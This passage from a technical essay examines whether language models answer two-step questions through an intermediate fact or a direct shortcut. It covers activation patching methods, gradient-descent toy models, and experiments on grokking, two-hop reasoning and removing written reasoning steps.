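where $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$ are copies of the input $x_0$. If all four contain "Dallas", the formula describes the original network. Suppose that $f_1$ writes the state. The paths from $q$ and $s$ pass through $f_1$, while those from $p$ and $r$ bypass it, so switching $p$ and $r$ to "Oakland" gives the natural direct effect with $f_1$ as the mediator. Switching only $s$ tests whether $f_2$ uses the state, since $f_2$ then receives "Dallas" together with "California". Switching only $r$ tests whether $f_2$ uses the city itself, since it then receives "Oakland"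 together with "Texas". Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that the results are Pearl's path-specific effects, the kind that population data often cannot reveal.

A large model has too many paths to test one by one, so researchers pick a set of paths they think are important, feed the other prompt into all the rest, and measure how much the output changes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this on two heads in a small two-layer transformer that help it continue repeated text. After "I missed you so bad I missed you so", for example, the model predicts "bad". The standard account of how such heads work includes only a few connections, which explained 28.2% of the heads' effect on the model's predictions. Adding further paths raised the figure to 73.5%. So a simple mediated circuit can exist in a network but account for only a minority of the effect.

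### Which run to patch

The clean run produces the intended answer, and the corrupted run uses an altered prompt. Researchers can patch corrupted activations into the clean run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. A component is necessary if corrupting it this way breaks the answer. They can also patch clean activations into the corrupted run, which is called denoising, and a component is sufficient if its clean value restores the answer. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, labels its patching modes the same way.

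The last two rows of the table show that noising and denoising can give opposite results. Denoising detects both routes for $\max(x, m)$ and noising detects neither, while the reverse is true for $xm$.

Redundant routes also complicate tests of whole sets of paths. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical components, where any majority is enough to reproduce the output even though the remaining components also vote. In the $\max$ example, the hypothesis that only the mediated route matters and the hypothesis that only the direct route matters both pass the test when starting from $x = 1$. Both fail when starting from $x = 0$, so testing in both directions exposes the redundancy.

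Denoising can also overstate the importance of late components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then combines the two words. Restoring only the neuron's clean value recovers the answer, even though the head is just as necessary, because that value already reflects the head's output. Similarly, a late site that restores "Austin" may do so only because its clean value already contains "Austin".

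The method of corruption matters as well. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied multi-hop questions by adding random noise to the subject of the question and patching the resulting activations into the clean run. They measured

$$IE = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{patch}}$$

where each $P$ is the probability of the correct answer. Noise applied to "Dallas" can lower the probability of "Austin", but it doesn't point to any other state, so the researcher cannot check whether "Sacramento" rises in its place. It can also damage components that have nothing to do with which city the prompt names. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small prompts that ended in a number and a hyphen, after which it continued with another number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the input of one attention head reduced this to 82.5%, while substituting a different number left it at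 88.0%. They suggest that the head helps to recognise that a number is present, whatever its value.

A prompt about Oakland avoids this problem, but the two routes then favour different answers. When "California" replaces "Texas" and the input still contains "Dallas", the mediated route favours "Sacramento" and the direct route favours "Austin". The logit of "Austin" might barely change while that of "Sacramento" rises to match it. The difference between the two logits would shrink by the same amount if the "Austin" logit had dropped to match "Sacramento" instead, so researchers should report the two logits separately.

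### A second copy of the mediator

All of these procedures hold or change particular activations, but the claim being tested is about "Texas", which the network may represent in more than one place. Suppose the network writes "Texas" at the position of "Dallas" and copies it to the last position, and later heads read both copies. A researcher who knows only about the copy at the last position changes the city to Oakland and holds that copy at "Texas". The other copy changes to "California" and pushes the answer towards "Sacramento". The researcher records a direct effect, although every route from the city to the answer passes through a representation of the state.

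Let $m_1 = x$, $m_2 = x$ and $y = m_1 + m_2$. When $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the total effect is 2. The direct effect is 1 with respect to $m_1$ alone, but 0 with respect to $m_1$ and $m_2$ together. Pearl's definition correctly gives 1 in the first case, because that part of the effect bypasses $m_1$ and goes through $m_2$. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) describes such an effect in a statistical model as "not mediated by Z but still mediated by V".

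*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) raises the same possibility for activation patching and adds that backup components may become active when a patch disturbs the usual ones. Attribution graphs estimate many connections at once for a single prompt, but they also depend on whether the researcher has found every feature that represents the state.

Measuring neurons one at a time can greatly underestimate the indirect effect they carry together. When Vig and colleagues patched the neurons of GPT-2 small individually, the indirect effects summed to 4.0 on their scale, but patching them all together gave an indirect effect of 112.3. Anyone who used a single neuron as the mediator would have attributed nearly all of the effect to routes that bypass it.

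Patching too few activations makes the direct effect look too strong, but patching too many can hide it. Vig and colleagues note that patching all neurons must reproduce the total effect, because nothing can bypass the patch. The direct effect is then zero by construction. On the Dallas prompt, overwriting the entire residual stream at one layer would replace both "Texas" and "Dallas", so any effect of the city itself would count as mediated by the state. A convincing measurement of a direct effect would therefore hold every known copy of "Texas" fixed, leave "Dallas" free to change, and show that the effect doesn't shrink as the researcher fixes more candidate copies.

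Comparing two places in the same state avoids part of the search for sites that represent the state. If the prompt changes from Dallas to a small Texan town, every such site should still represent "Texas", including those nobody has found. A drop in the score for "Austin" could mean that Dallas has a direct link to "Austin" and the town does not. But the network may also represent "Texas" more weakly for an obscure town, or place the town in the wrong state, so the researcher would still need to check the sites that can be found.

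## Why training might favour one route over the other

Gradient descent adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces error on the training data, without reference to mediators or routes. It can still favour one route because how much a weight changes depends on the other weights along its path.

### A network with three weights

A toy network illustrates the effect, though it is far simpler than any language model. A direct weight $a$ connects the input $x$ to the output. A mediated route multiplies the input by $b$ to produce the mediator, then multiplies the mediator by $c$. The output is

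$$y = (a + bc)\,x$$

and the target is $x$ itself. Any weights with $a + bc = 1$ are exactly right, so the network can use the direct route alone ($a = 1$), the mediated route alone ($b = c = 1$) or a mixture. Let $r = 1 - a - bc$ be the remaining error, and scale the inputs so that $x^2$ averages 1. If training minimises $r^2/2$ in very small steps, the weights change at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt} = r, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = c\,r, \qquad \frac{dc}{dt} = b\,r$$

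Training adjusts the direct weight in proportion to the error, but it adjusts $b$ in proportion to the error multiplied by $c$. This is because $b$ affects the output only through $c$, so changing $b$ has little effect while $c$ is close to zero.

Suppose training starts from $a = 0$ and $b = c = 0.01$. The direct weight $a$ at first grows 100 times as fast as the other two. Dividing the second equation by the first gives $db/da = c = b$, so $b$ and $c$ grow only as $0.01e^{a}$. When the error reaches zero, $b$ and $c$ are about 0.027, $a$ is about 0.999, and the product $bc$ is about 0.0007. Almost all of the input's effect on the output is then direct.

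If training starts from $a = 0$ and $b = c = 0.9$ instead, the mediated route already supplies 81% of the answer. The direct weight stops near 0.07, because the error is then zero and none of the three weights changes any further. Repeating the same examples has no effect, because the network lacks the separate Hebbian rule that kept training the second route in the brain models of habit.

A language model could resemble either run. If it learns that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas before it sees the two cities together, little error remains to train a direct link between them. Developers usually shuffle the training text, so what a model learns first probably depends mostly on how often each kind of sentence appears.

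### Longer chains and shorter paths

Every extra link makes a route slower to start. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, study parallel pathways made of linear layers. Early in training, each layer of a pathway with $L$ layers grows at a rate proportional to

$$\sigma^{(L-1)/L}$$

where $\sigma$ is the pathway's current contribution to the output. At $\sigma = 0.0001$ this factor is 1 for a single link, 0.01 for two links and about 0.002 for three. With small steps, the pathway that gets ahead takes nearly all the work. The derivation assumes that the weights start small, that the layers within a pathway are equally strong, and that they line up with the structure of the target.

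Depth does not always slow learning this much. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) shows that, for a special class of initial weights, even very deep linear networks learn with only a finite delay compared with shallow ones. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) finds that whether one pathway finishes learning before another begins depends on how unevenly the initial weights are spread across layers. In the two-pathway linear networks of *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023), an early, temporary deficit in one pathway had a lasting effect. The other pathway carried more of the learned feature, and this imbalance was greater in deeper networks.

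Veit and colleagues also measured which paths through a residual network carry the training signal. In their 54-block image classifier, the gradient that reached the first layer along a single path shrank roughly exponentially with the path's length in blocks. After multiplying by the number of paths of each length, they found that almost all the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the total. They then trained a new network with only 23 of its 54 blocks active in each batch, so that it learned mostly from paths of about that length. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network, and the difference was not statistically significant.

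These short paths may still be indirect, since five blocks are probably enough to look up a state and then its capital. The result shows only that gradient descent can train such networks without very long chains.

### After the error is gone

Once the toy network's output is correct, training on the error alone does not shift the computation from one route to the other. Developers often add weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which can cause such a shift. The sum is 1 for the direct solution $a = 1$ and 2 for the mediated solution $b = c = 1$. For mixtures with $b = c$, it is $1 + (1-a)^2$, which falls steadily as the direct route's weight $a$ rises from 0 to 1.

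Weight decay shrinks each weight in proportion to its size, which creates a small error that gradient descent then corrects. Decay barely reduces a small direct weight, while the corrections increase it, so it grows as $b$ and $c$ shrink. In the run that started from $b = c = 0.9$, with a step size of 0.1 and an added penalty of 0.0005 times the sum of the squared weights, the network fits the data within about 20 steps. The mediated route's share of the answer then takes roughly 11,000 steps to fall to half and 67,000 to fall to a tenth, while the output stays within about 0.1% of the target.

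Weight decay keeps reintroducing a small error, and the gradient from that error trains the direct weight. This looks much like habit formation, but the mediated route doesn't train the direct one.

Large steps can have a similar effect. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ can't settle at a solution where the error surface curves too steeply, specifically where its sharpness (the largest curvature in any direction) exceeds $2/\eta$. It overshoots back and forth instead. In the toy network the sharpness of an exact solution is

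$$1 + b^2 + c^2$$

which is 1 for the direct route alone and 3 for the mediated route alone. Starting again from $b = c = 0.9$, but with a step size of 1 and no weight decay, the error swings between positive and negative several times. The network then settles with $a$ near 0.88 and $bc$ near 0.12. The swings drain the mediated route because its weights change in proportion to their own size. A weight that rises by 10% and then falls by 10% ends at 99% of its old value, whereas equal steps up and down return $a$ to where it started.

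Kim and Lee reach a different conclusion for longer pathways. With two pathways of 20 layers each, splitting the work equally reduces the sharpness to about 54% of its value when one pathway does all the work, so large steps spread the work out. They saw the same redistribution in a small nonlinear network with two pathways. They also argue that the solution is sharper when a shallow pathway does all the work than when a deep one does, but this does not hold in the toy network, where the one-link route gives the flattest solution. Their tests with unequal depths used pathways of three to seven layers, and none used a single direct link.

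### What the mediated route saves

The toy network stores one fact per link, so it leaves out the main advantage of an intermediate step, which is that many questions can reuse it. With 1,000 people and 20 relations between them, such as "mother" or "boss", there are 20,000 single facts of the form "Bob's mother is Alice" but $1{,}000 \times 20 \times 20 = 400{,}000$ two-step questions of the form "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" A network that relies on direct routes has to memorise the answer to each two-step question separately.

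Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, express this count in bits. With $N$ people and $R$ relations, memorising every two-step answer takes about $N R^2 \log_2 N$ bits, or 4 million in this example. Storing each single fact once takes $N R \log_2 N$ bits, or 200,000. A transformer probably can't achieve the full saving without writing out the middle step, because information moves only forward through the layers. Once it has found Bob's mother in a middle layer, it can't return to an earlier layer to look up her boss, so it needs a second copy of the facts in later layers. This raises the total to 400,000 bits. Earlier research estimated that transformers store about two bits per parameter, so the mediated route would take around 200,000 parameters and the memorised answers around 2 million.

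Johnston and colleagues trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on such questions, and the two-copy account best fitted the models' capacity. The fit was only approximate, since the models stored about 1.6 bits per parameter even on single facts.

How much storage the mediated route saves depends on how many two-step questions appear in the training data. A network that already stores 20,000 single facts needs another 20,000 entries to hold the second copy that this route requires. If the data contain fewer than 20,000 distinct two-step answers, which is 5% of those possible, memorising them takes less space. Ordinary text probably covers only a small share of the possible combinations. Storage alone could therefore favour direct links for a few familiar pairs, even though it favours the mediated route when a model must answer every possible two-step question.

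A network can also fail to find the solution that needs less capacity. In one experiment, Johnston and colleagues gave each person only four relations and four other properties. They showed ten two-step questions for every single-step one, so each distinct two-step question appeared 2.5 times as often as each single fact. The small models memorised two-step answers, learned little about the single facts and failed on every kind of held-out question. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the memorised answers had filled the models' capacity, so the models could not learn the single facts without first getting worse at the two-step questions.

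### A race between pathways

Reuse also affects how fast training strengthens a route. Suppose the toy network handles 100 Texan towns, each with its own direct weight and its own first link, while all of them share the second link from "Texas" to "Austin". If the direct weights start at zero and the links at 0.01, the shared link receives a training signal from every town and at first grows as fast as each direct weight. By the end of training, the mediated route supplies about 62% of each answer, compared with less than 0.1% with one town and about 89% with 1,000.

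Sharing also reverses the effect of weight decay. For 100 towns, the weight penalty is 100 using only direct routes and at least 20 using only the mediated route. The penalty is lowest when 90% of each answer goes through the shared link. Weight decay would then shift the network from the direct routes towards the mediated one. Grokking goes in the same direction, with a network changing late in training from memorised answers to a general rule. This may help explain why Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, found that weight decay brought a small transformer's first-hop representations closer to those of the bridge entity.

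Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, derived the advantage of sharing for a broader class of networks. Their task connects $M$ kinds of input to $M$ kinds of output, which gives $M^2$ combinations, and each combination can have its own hidden pathway or share one with others. If $P$ combinations share a pathway, the strength $B_1$ of its first and last layers and the strength $B_2$ of its hidden layer change as

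$$\frac{dB_1}{dt} \propto \frac{\sqrt{P}}{M^2}\, B_1 B_2\, E, \qquad \frac{dB_2}{dt} \propto \frac{P}{M^2}\, B_1^2\, E$$

where $E$ is the remaining error. With ten inputs and ten outputs, a pathway shared by all 100 combinations therefore learns 100 times as fast in its hidden layer as a dedicated pathway of the same strength, and ten times as fast in its other layers. The pathways compete to remove the same error, so the most widely shared one comes to dominate.

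A network that shares its pathways can also handle combinations absent from its training data. In simulations, it did so reliably once training covered about 40% of the combinations. Experiments with transformed images of digits and everyday objects gave a similar figure.

The derivation assumes that the researchers fix in advance which pathways are active for each input, and that every active pathway is linear. It also requires the correlations in the data to have a compatible structure, so that the network can learn each pattern independently. The initial weights must also be small. Networks with large initial weights fitted the training data but failed on new combinations. The competing pathways all have the same number of layers, so this analysis does not compare a short direct route with a longer shared one.

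*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to ReLU networks, a common nonlinear type, while keeping the same assumptions about the data and the alignment of the weights. One of the paper's tasks allowed either a simple linear solution or a more complex nonlinear one. The network learned whichever solution the theory predicted it would learn faster. This was sometimes the nonlinear one, even though a linear solution would have worked perfectly, so simplicity alone did not decide the outcome.

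### When to expect each route

Training should favour a direct route when the model starts with small weights, often sees the two ends of the chain together before it has learned the individual facts, and needs the middle term for few other questions. Dallas meets only some of these conditions, because many other towns share the link from Texas to Austin. Even so, if one city appeared far more often than the rest in the 100-town toy network's training data, the network would do most of its learning about that city before the shared link had grown. It would end up with a mostly direct route for that city and a mediated route for the others.

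Training favours the mediated route when the model already knows both individual facts, or when it learns the second fact quickly because many questions share it. Training also favours this route when the data contain too many combinations to memorise easily.

After a network learns a mediated route that works, it can shift to a direct one only if something keeps changing its weights. Weight decay can cause this shift if few questions share the middle term, and so can training steps that are too large for the mediated solution to be stable. The mediated route may also leave some errors, which would continue to train the direct route.

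*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports a related change in a two-layer transformer. Each training example contained two labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by another image of one of those characters for the model to label. The model first learned to find the matching character and copy its label. Later it relied mainly on associations stored in its weights, although it still needed the correct label to appear in the example.

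When Singh and colleagues made the query image identical to the matching one, the copying strategy persisted. Perhaps matching was unreliable when the two images of a character differed, and the remaining errors trained the stored associations. The two strategies also shared nearly all of the second layer, and the slow growth of the stored associations helped the copying strategy to emerge. Theories of a race between separate pathways omit this cooperation, so they may overstate how purely the strategies compete in a transformer.

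## Experiments on networks trained from scratch on two-step tasks

The training text of a commercial model is too large to search for every sentence that links Dallas to Austin, so researchers cannot tell whether the model memorized a correct answer or inferred it. To avoid this problem, they invent entities and relations and connect them at random. They then train a small transformer on single facts, equivalent to "Dallas is in Texas", and usually on some of the two-hop questions that combine them, and keep the rest for testing. The network can answer the training questions from memory, but it can reliably answer the withheld ones only if it has combined single facts in some way.

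### Memorised links come first

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design that most later studies follow. The researchers gave each of 2,000 entities 20 random relations to other entities, making 40,000 facts, and trained an eight-layer transformer similar to GPT-2. The training data included every fact on its own, along with two-hop questions built from 95% of the facts, the composed facts. The other 5%, the isolated facts, appeared in none of the two-hop questions used for training.

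In one run, training included 7.2 two-hop questions for every composed fact. The network answered over 99% of its training questions correctly after about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on withheld questions about composed facts had not exceeded 9.2% by then. That accuracy kept rising and approached 100% after around 50 times as many steps, a delayed improvement called grokking.

Wang and colleagues compared snapshots of the network from this period to find out what had changed inside it. Each prompt had three tokens: the subject, the first relation and the second relation. They replaced the layer 5 activation at the first relation's position with the one from a run with a different first relation, and counted how often the answer changed. It rarely changed at the start of grokking and changed much more often at the end.

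The questions came from the training set, and the network had answered them correctly throughout, so its answers stayed the same while the route to them changed. A claim that one route replaced another requires this kind of evidence. But the order is the reverse of habit formation, because a mediated route replaced a direct one.

The same measurements suggest that little information about the subject bypassed the new route. That information has to cross layer 5 at one of the three positions. After grokking, the activation at the subject's position had little effect on the answer, and the activation at the last position did not depend on the subject or the first relation. That leaves the position of the first relation, where the logit lens decoded the bridge entity.

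The delay between learning the direct route and learning the mediated route depends on the training data. With 18 two-hop questions per composed fact, the network reached 96.7% on the withheld questions before its training accuracy had levelled off, so it hardly ever relied on memory alone. Adding more entities while keeping this ratio fixed did not shorten the delay. Wang and colleagues explain the effect of the ratio by the storage that the mediated route saves, which grows as the ratio rises. Stronger weight decay also made grokking faster, as expected from that explanation.

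### A bridge entity that is readable before it is used

The patch in this experiment replaces everything at one position, so it would also change the answer if the network had only stored "Dallas" and "state" together there for a later layer to look up as a pair. Two later studies used more specific patches.

In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) took the layer 5 activation from one two-hop question and inserted it while the network processed another. For example, the first question might ask for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the second for the governor of the state containing Oakland. If the activation represents Texas and later layers use it, the patched network should name the governor of Texas. Neither question has that answer, so the patch cannot produce it by copying a finished answer. The patch almost never produced the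 predicted answer while the network was still memorising, but it did once the network could answer questions withheld from training.

Yet the logit lens identified the correct bridge entity in 92.1% of cases during the memorising stage, compared with 98.8% in the next stage. In a transformer, each position receives information only from earlier positions, so the activation at "state" is identical whether the prompt ends there or goes on to ask for the capital. When the prompt ends there, the network has to output "Texas". Training on single facts therefore makes "Texas" readable to the logit lens at that position, whether or not the network uses it to answer two-hop questions.

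Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested whether the network represents an entity the same way regardless of which fact leads to it. They replaced the activation for "Texas" in a question about Dallas with one from a different fact whose answer is also Texas, and checked whether the network still answered correctly. To ensure the last position did not already contain the answer, they also replaced its content with content from a question that has a different answer.

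The substitution mostly failed early in training. It began to work for activations from composed facts as the network learned to answer the withheld questions, and later for activations from isolated facts. The isolated facts are more telling because no training question had combined them with anything, so the network could not have memorised an answer for the pair of subject and relation. Later layers must have used something the activation shared with other activations for Texas.

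Ye and colleagues found that a network can also learn the middle step without seeing it stated. When they removed some single facts from training but kept two-hop questions that depend on them, the network could state the missing facts. In the running example, it would have learned that Dallas is in Texas from questions whose answers never mention Texas. When they removed all the single facts, the network still learned to answer two-hop questions withheld from training, but it took longer.

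### Facts that training never combined

These networks' failures might look like evidence for shortcuts. Wang et al. found that accuracy on questions combining two isolated facts stayed at zero for 2 million training steps, although the network had learned both facts. Ye et al. and Zhang et al. also tested questions combining one isolated fact with one composed fact, and found that the networks had difficulty only when the isolated fact was needed for the second step. The last column of the table gives results from Zhang et al. for a network whose upper and lower layers share weights.

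| First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Network with shared layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| composed | composed | reaches 100% after long training | 100% |
| isolated | composed | improves later | 97% |
| composed | isolated | stays near chance | 97% |
| isolated | isolated | stays near chance | 84% |

The network looks up the second fact in its upper layers, so those layers need their own copy of it. They acquire that copy only if the fact has served as a second step in training. Ye and colleagues confirmed this by using some facts in two-step training questions only as the first step. The network then failed on withheld questions that needed those facts as the second step, even though it could use them as the first. The more often a fact appeared as a second step in training, the sooner the network learned to answer withheld questions that ended with it.

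Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear function to predict the final activation from the activation at layer 5. It worked almost perfectly for single facts, which suggests that the answer is already present at layer 5 and the upper layers only convert it into an output, so training on single facts does not train them to look anything up. The function fitted two-hop questions much less well, because the upper layers still had to combine the bridge entity with the second relation.

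Sharing weights between the lower and upper layers lets the network use one store of facts for both steps and forces the layers to use a common format. In the standard network, the cosine similarity between the layer 5 activation for the bridge entity and the early activation for the same entity as an input word was about 0, where 1 means the same direction. With shared weights, it was 0.81. The method also worked on natural-language questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, although accuracy fell to 66% when both facts were isolated.

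Wang and colleagues found further support in a task that compares two entities, such as deciding which of two people is older. The network can look up both ages at once in its lower layers, so it doesn't need a second copy of the facts. It also succeeded with isolated facts on this task.

A model that can recall two facts separately but cannot combine them may compute the bridge entity correctly and then lack the second fact in the layers where it is needed. The failure therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model relies on a direct route.

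### Longer chains need far more data

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) extended the design to chains of three and four facts. They arranged 500 invented people in five tiers of 100 and linked each person to people in the next tier through 20 relations, such as "instructor". This allows 40,000 two-hop, 800,000 three-hop and 16 million four-hop questions that start from the lowest tier.

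Training on 20,000 two-hop questions was enough for 99.9% accuracy on withheld ones. Three-hop questions required 200,000 examples, which gave 94.6% accuracy, compared with 4.9% for 100,000. Four-hop questions required 2 million, and accuracy was 6.3% with 1 million. Each extra hop therefore required ten times as many examples, although the examples made up a smaller share of the possible questions each time.

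The number of training examples needed depends more on the number of possible combinations than on the number of steps. When Yao and colleagues fixed the first two relations of every four-hop question, 20,000 examples were enough again. Fixing these relations also means that a direct route takes little storage, because the network can store one link from each starting person to the result of the first two steps, which would skip the first bridge entity. Yao and colleagues did not check whether this happened, because they ran their internal tests only on a network trained with the full range of relations.

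In that network, linear probes could read all three intermediate people and the final answer from the activation at the last position of the prompt. To find out which of these the network used, the researchers chose pairs of questions that differed in one intermediate person but shared the other two and the answer. They copied the last-position activation from one question into the other, layer by layer, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. Because both questions had the same answer, the patch could lower this probability only by giving the next step the wrong person to start from.

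Replacing the first intermediate person had the largest effect at layer 1, and replacing the second mainly had an effect at layers 2 and 3. The network therefore worked through the chain one step at a time.

Yao and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, a transformer needs a number of layers that grows with the number of steps $k$:

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

Here $p$ is the number of bits per activation value, $d$ is the width of the network and $H$ is the number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes that the network's attention pattern does not depend on which person the question names. For a network of this size (width 768, 12 heads, 16-bit values), the denominator is about 1.2 million. The bound would require a second layer only for chains of over a million steps, so it does not rule out a direct route for a four-hop question. The evidence for step-by-step lookup comes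 from the patching.

Training on shorter chains first reduced the number of four-hop examples a network needed from 2 million to 100,000. This training started with two-hop questions and added three-hop ones before the four-hop ones. Mixing the same questions together from the start helped much less. In the staged version, the lookup of the first person formed early, and later stages added further lookups. This fits the argument that training is more likely to produce a mediated route when the network already has the parts of that route.

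### A direct route that generalises

Lin and colleagues' theory shows that success on withheld questions does not always indicate a mediated route, although the studies so far suggest that it does. They trained networks on single facts without any two-hop questions, and the networks could not answer two-hop questions. They then added training examples, which they call an identity bridge, in which the network sees a bridge entity and repeats it, such as "Texas" followed by "Texas". With these examples, the networks began to answer two-hop questions that they had never seen.

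To explain the result, Lin and colleagues analysed a one-layer model in which every input word adds a fixed score to each possible answer. Let $W_{x,y}$ be the score that word $x$ gives to answer $y$. The total score for "Austin" is then

$$W_{\text{Dallas},\,\text{Austin}} + W_{\text{state},\,\text{Austin}} + W_{\text{capital},\,\text{Austin}}$$

The words "state" and "capital" add the same scores whichever city the question names. The model can therefore choose Austin over Sacramento only if "Dallas" itself adds more to Austin's score than to Sacramento's, and no training example pairs Dallas with Austin. Lin and colleagues prove that the link from Dallas to Austin forms in the model's optimal solution if and only if training includes the identity bridge. The proof covers one first relation, one second relation and many entities.

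A simplified version shows where the link comes from. Record how strongly a city and its state each favour the correct state and the correct capital:

| | Correct state | Correct capital |
|---|---|---|
| City | 1 | $x$ |
| State | 1 | 1 |

Training on the single facts sets the city's preference for its state and the state's preference for its capital. The identity bridge sets the state's preference for itself. Nothing in the data sets $x$. However, long training by gradient descent favours score tables with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the table's singular values and tends to be small when rows repeat one another. For $x$ between 0 and 1, this sum is

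$$\sqrt{x^2 - 2x + 5}$$

The sum falls from 2.24 at $x = 0$ to its minimum of 2 at $x = 1$, so the solution with the smallest sum includes a link from the city to the capital. Without the identity bridge, the entry for the state's preference for itself can also vary. If both free entries are 0, the sum is already at its minimum of 2, so minimizing it does not require the link.

Lin and colleagues call this a shortcut because the model never looks up Texas on the way to Austin. But at $x = 1$ the two rows are identical, so the model gives "Dallas" the same internal vector as "Texas". One could equally say that the first step happens as soon as the model processes "Dallas". *Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) describes a similar mechanism in a simplified transformer. Training gives entities that share a property nearly the same internal vector, and what the network learns about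 one then transfers to the other. An identity bridge makes "Texas" share a property with "Dallas", because both now lead to the output "Texas".

Xu and colleagues also prove that the order of training matters in this model. If the model first learns which entities are similar, facts it later learns about one of them transfer to the other. If it learns the facts first, it can fit all the training data and still fail to transfer them.

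Giving a city the same vector as its state works only if the network needs no other fact about the city. If some questions are also about the city's mayor, the city's vector can't match both the state's and the mayor's. In the one-layer model, the city can then favour several possible answers, but the first relation can't reliably determine which one is chosen. Consistent with this, accuracy fell as Lin and colleagues increased the number of first relations from one to nine.

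Accuracy declined in much the same way in standard GPT-2 networks and in small networks built like Meta's LLaMA, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma. Lin and colleagues conclude from this, and from similar patterns in GPT-2's output scores, that standard transformers tend to solve the task through a shortcut. Matching accuracy curves are weaker evidence than an experiment that holds the bridge entity fixed while changing the subject. A network with a mediated route might also do worse with more relations because it has more to learn.

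Both sets of findings can be right because the training data differ. Wang and colleagues included hundreds of thousands of two-hop questions, which trained the upper layers to use the bridge entity, while Lin and colleagues included none, so nothing directly trained a second lookup. In Lin and colleagues' networks, stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights restored much of the lost accuracy. Both changes bring the activation for "Dallas, state" closer to that for "Texas".

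### The missing test for habits

None of these studies tests whether a direct route later replaces a mediated one. Wang and colleagues continued one experiment to 2 million training steps, well after accuracy on the held-out questions about composed facts had approached 100%, but they report patching results only for the period of grokking.

Their data are also poorly suited to finding shortcuts learned through repetition. They sampled two-hop questions at random, so there was no equivalent of the Dallas question that appeared far more often than the rest. Each second fact was also used in several training questions, which favours a shared lookup. A better experiment would take a network that has grokked, continue training it with a few questions repeated thousands of times, and then apply the swap test to these questions and to rarer ones.

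There are also reasons to doubt that small networks trained on invented facts develop as large models do. The difference in data is probably more serious than the difference in size. Random facts have no patterns, whereas real cities resemble their neighbours and some appear in text far more often than others. As for size, Wang and colleagues found that larger networks behaved the same way and learned in fewer steps, and Yao and colleagues found a similar need for data in models with up to 770 million parameters. Ye and colleagues note that large models hold much richer knowledge and probably combine it differently, and they present their findings only as preliminary guidance.

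Natural text may also contain too few combined facts for grokking. According to Pan and colleagues, one study found that adding artificial two-hop examples to real-world data could raise the ratio enough. Another found that during large-scale training, models switch from memorising to generalising at different times in different subject areas. A large model could then answer some two-hop questions from memory and others through the bridge entity, and a test averaged over many subjects would miss the difference.

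## Experiments that train away written steps or search

A model can answer the Dallas question by writing "Dallas is in Texas" before "Austin". Researchers can train a model to write this middle sentence, then continue training on examples that omit it. This is the closest experimental counterpart of habit formation because the model first practices with the explicit step and then without it.

A network trained to leave out a longer chain of written steps may do one of three things instead. It may compute the same intermediate values in its activations and use them. It may compute some of the values and skip the rest. Or it may link the input directly to the answer, so that the answer no longer depends on any intermediate value. For example, a model that has stopped writing "Texas" may still use the state internally. Accuracy can be the same in all three cases, so researchers have to intervene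 on the activations to tell them apart.

### Removing the steps a few tokens at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, started with models that wrote out a chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning steps before an answer. For 12 × 34, the model first learned to write 48 + 360 and then 408. Later training examples left out the first token of this working, then the first two, until only the question and the answer remained. If $x$ is the question, $z_1, \dots, z_m$ are the tokens of the working and $y$ is the answer, then training with the first $s$ tokens removed minimises

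$$-\log P_\theta(y, z_{s+1}, \dots, z_m \mid x)$$

Each removal made the error jump, because the model had to work without a token it had been trained to write. Deng and colleagues reduced the jumps by resetting the optimiser's stored gradient statistics after each removal. About 2% of the time they also removed more tokens than the schedule required, which partly trained the model for the next stage. For seven-digit numbers, whose working takes 148 tokens, they removed eight tokens per pass through the data. Removing 16 per pass worked less well, and so did removing tokens from the end of the working first.

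After this training, GPT-2 Small multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing any steps, and was 11 times as fast as when it wrote them. The same model trained only on questions and answers reached 29% on four-digit numbers and 0% on nine-digit ones. The gains were smaller on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Mistral 7B scored 51% after gradual removal, compared with 68% when it wrote its steps and 38% when trained only on questions and answers. Phi-3 3.8B scored 31% after gradual removal, 74% with written steps and 28% when trained only on questions and answers, so training on the steps did little to help it answer without them.

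If shortcuts form the way habits do, using a route with intermediate steps should train a direct route. In the multiplication experiments, working through written steps clearly did train the model to multiply without writing them, but only because the experimenters deleted the steps.

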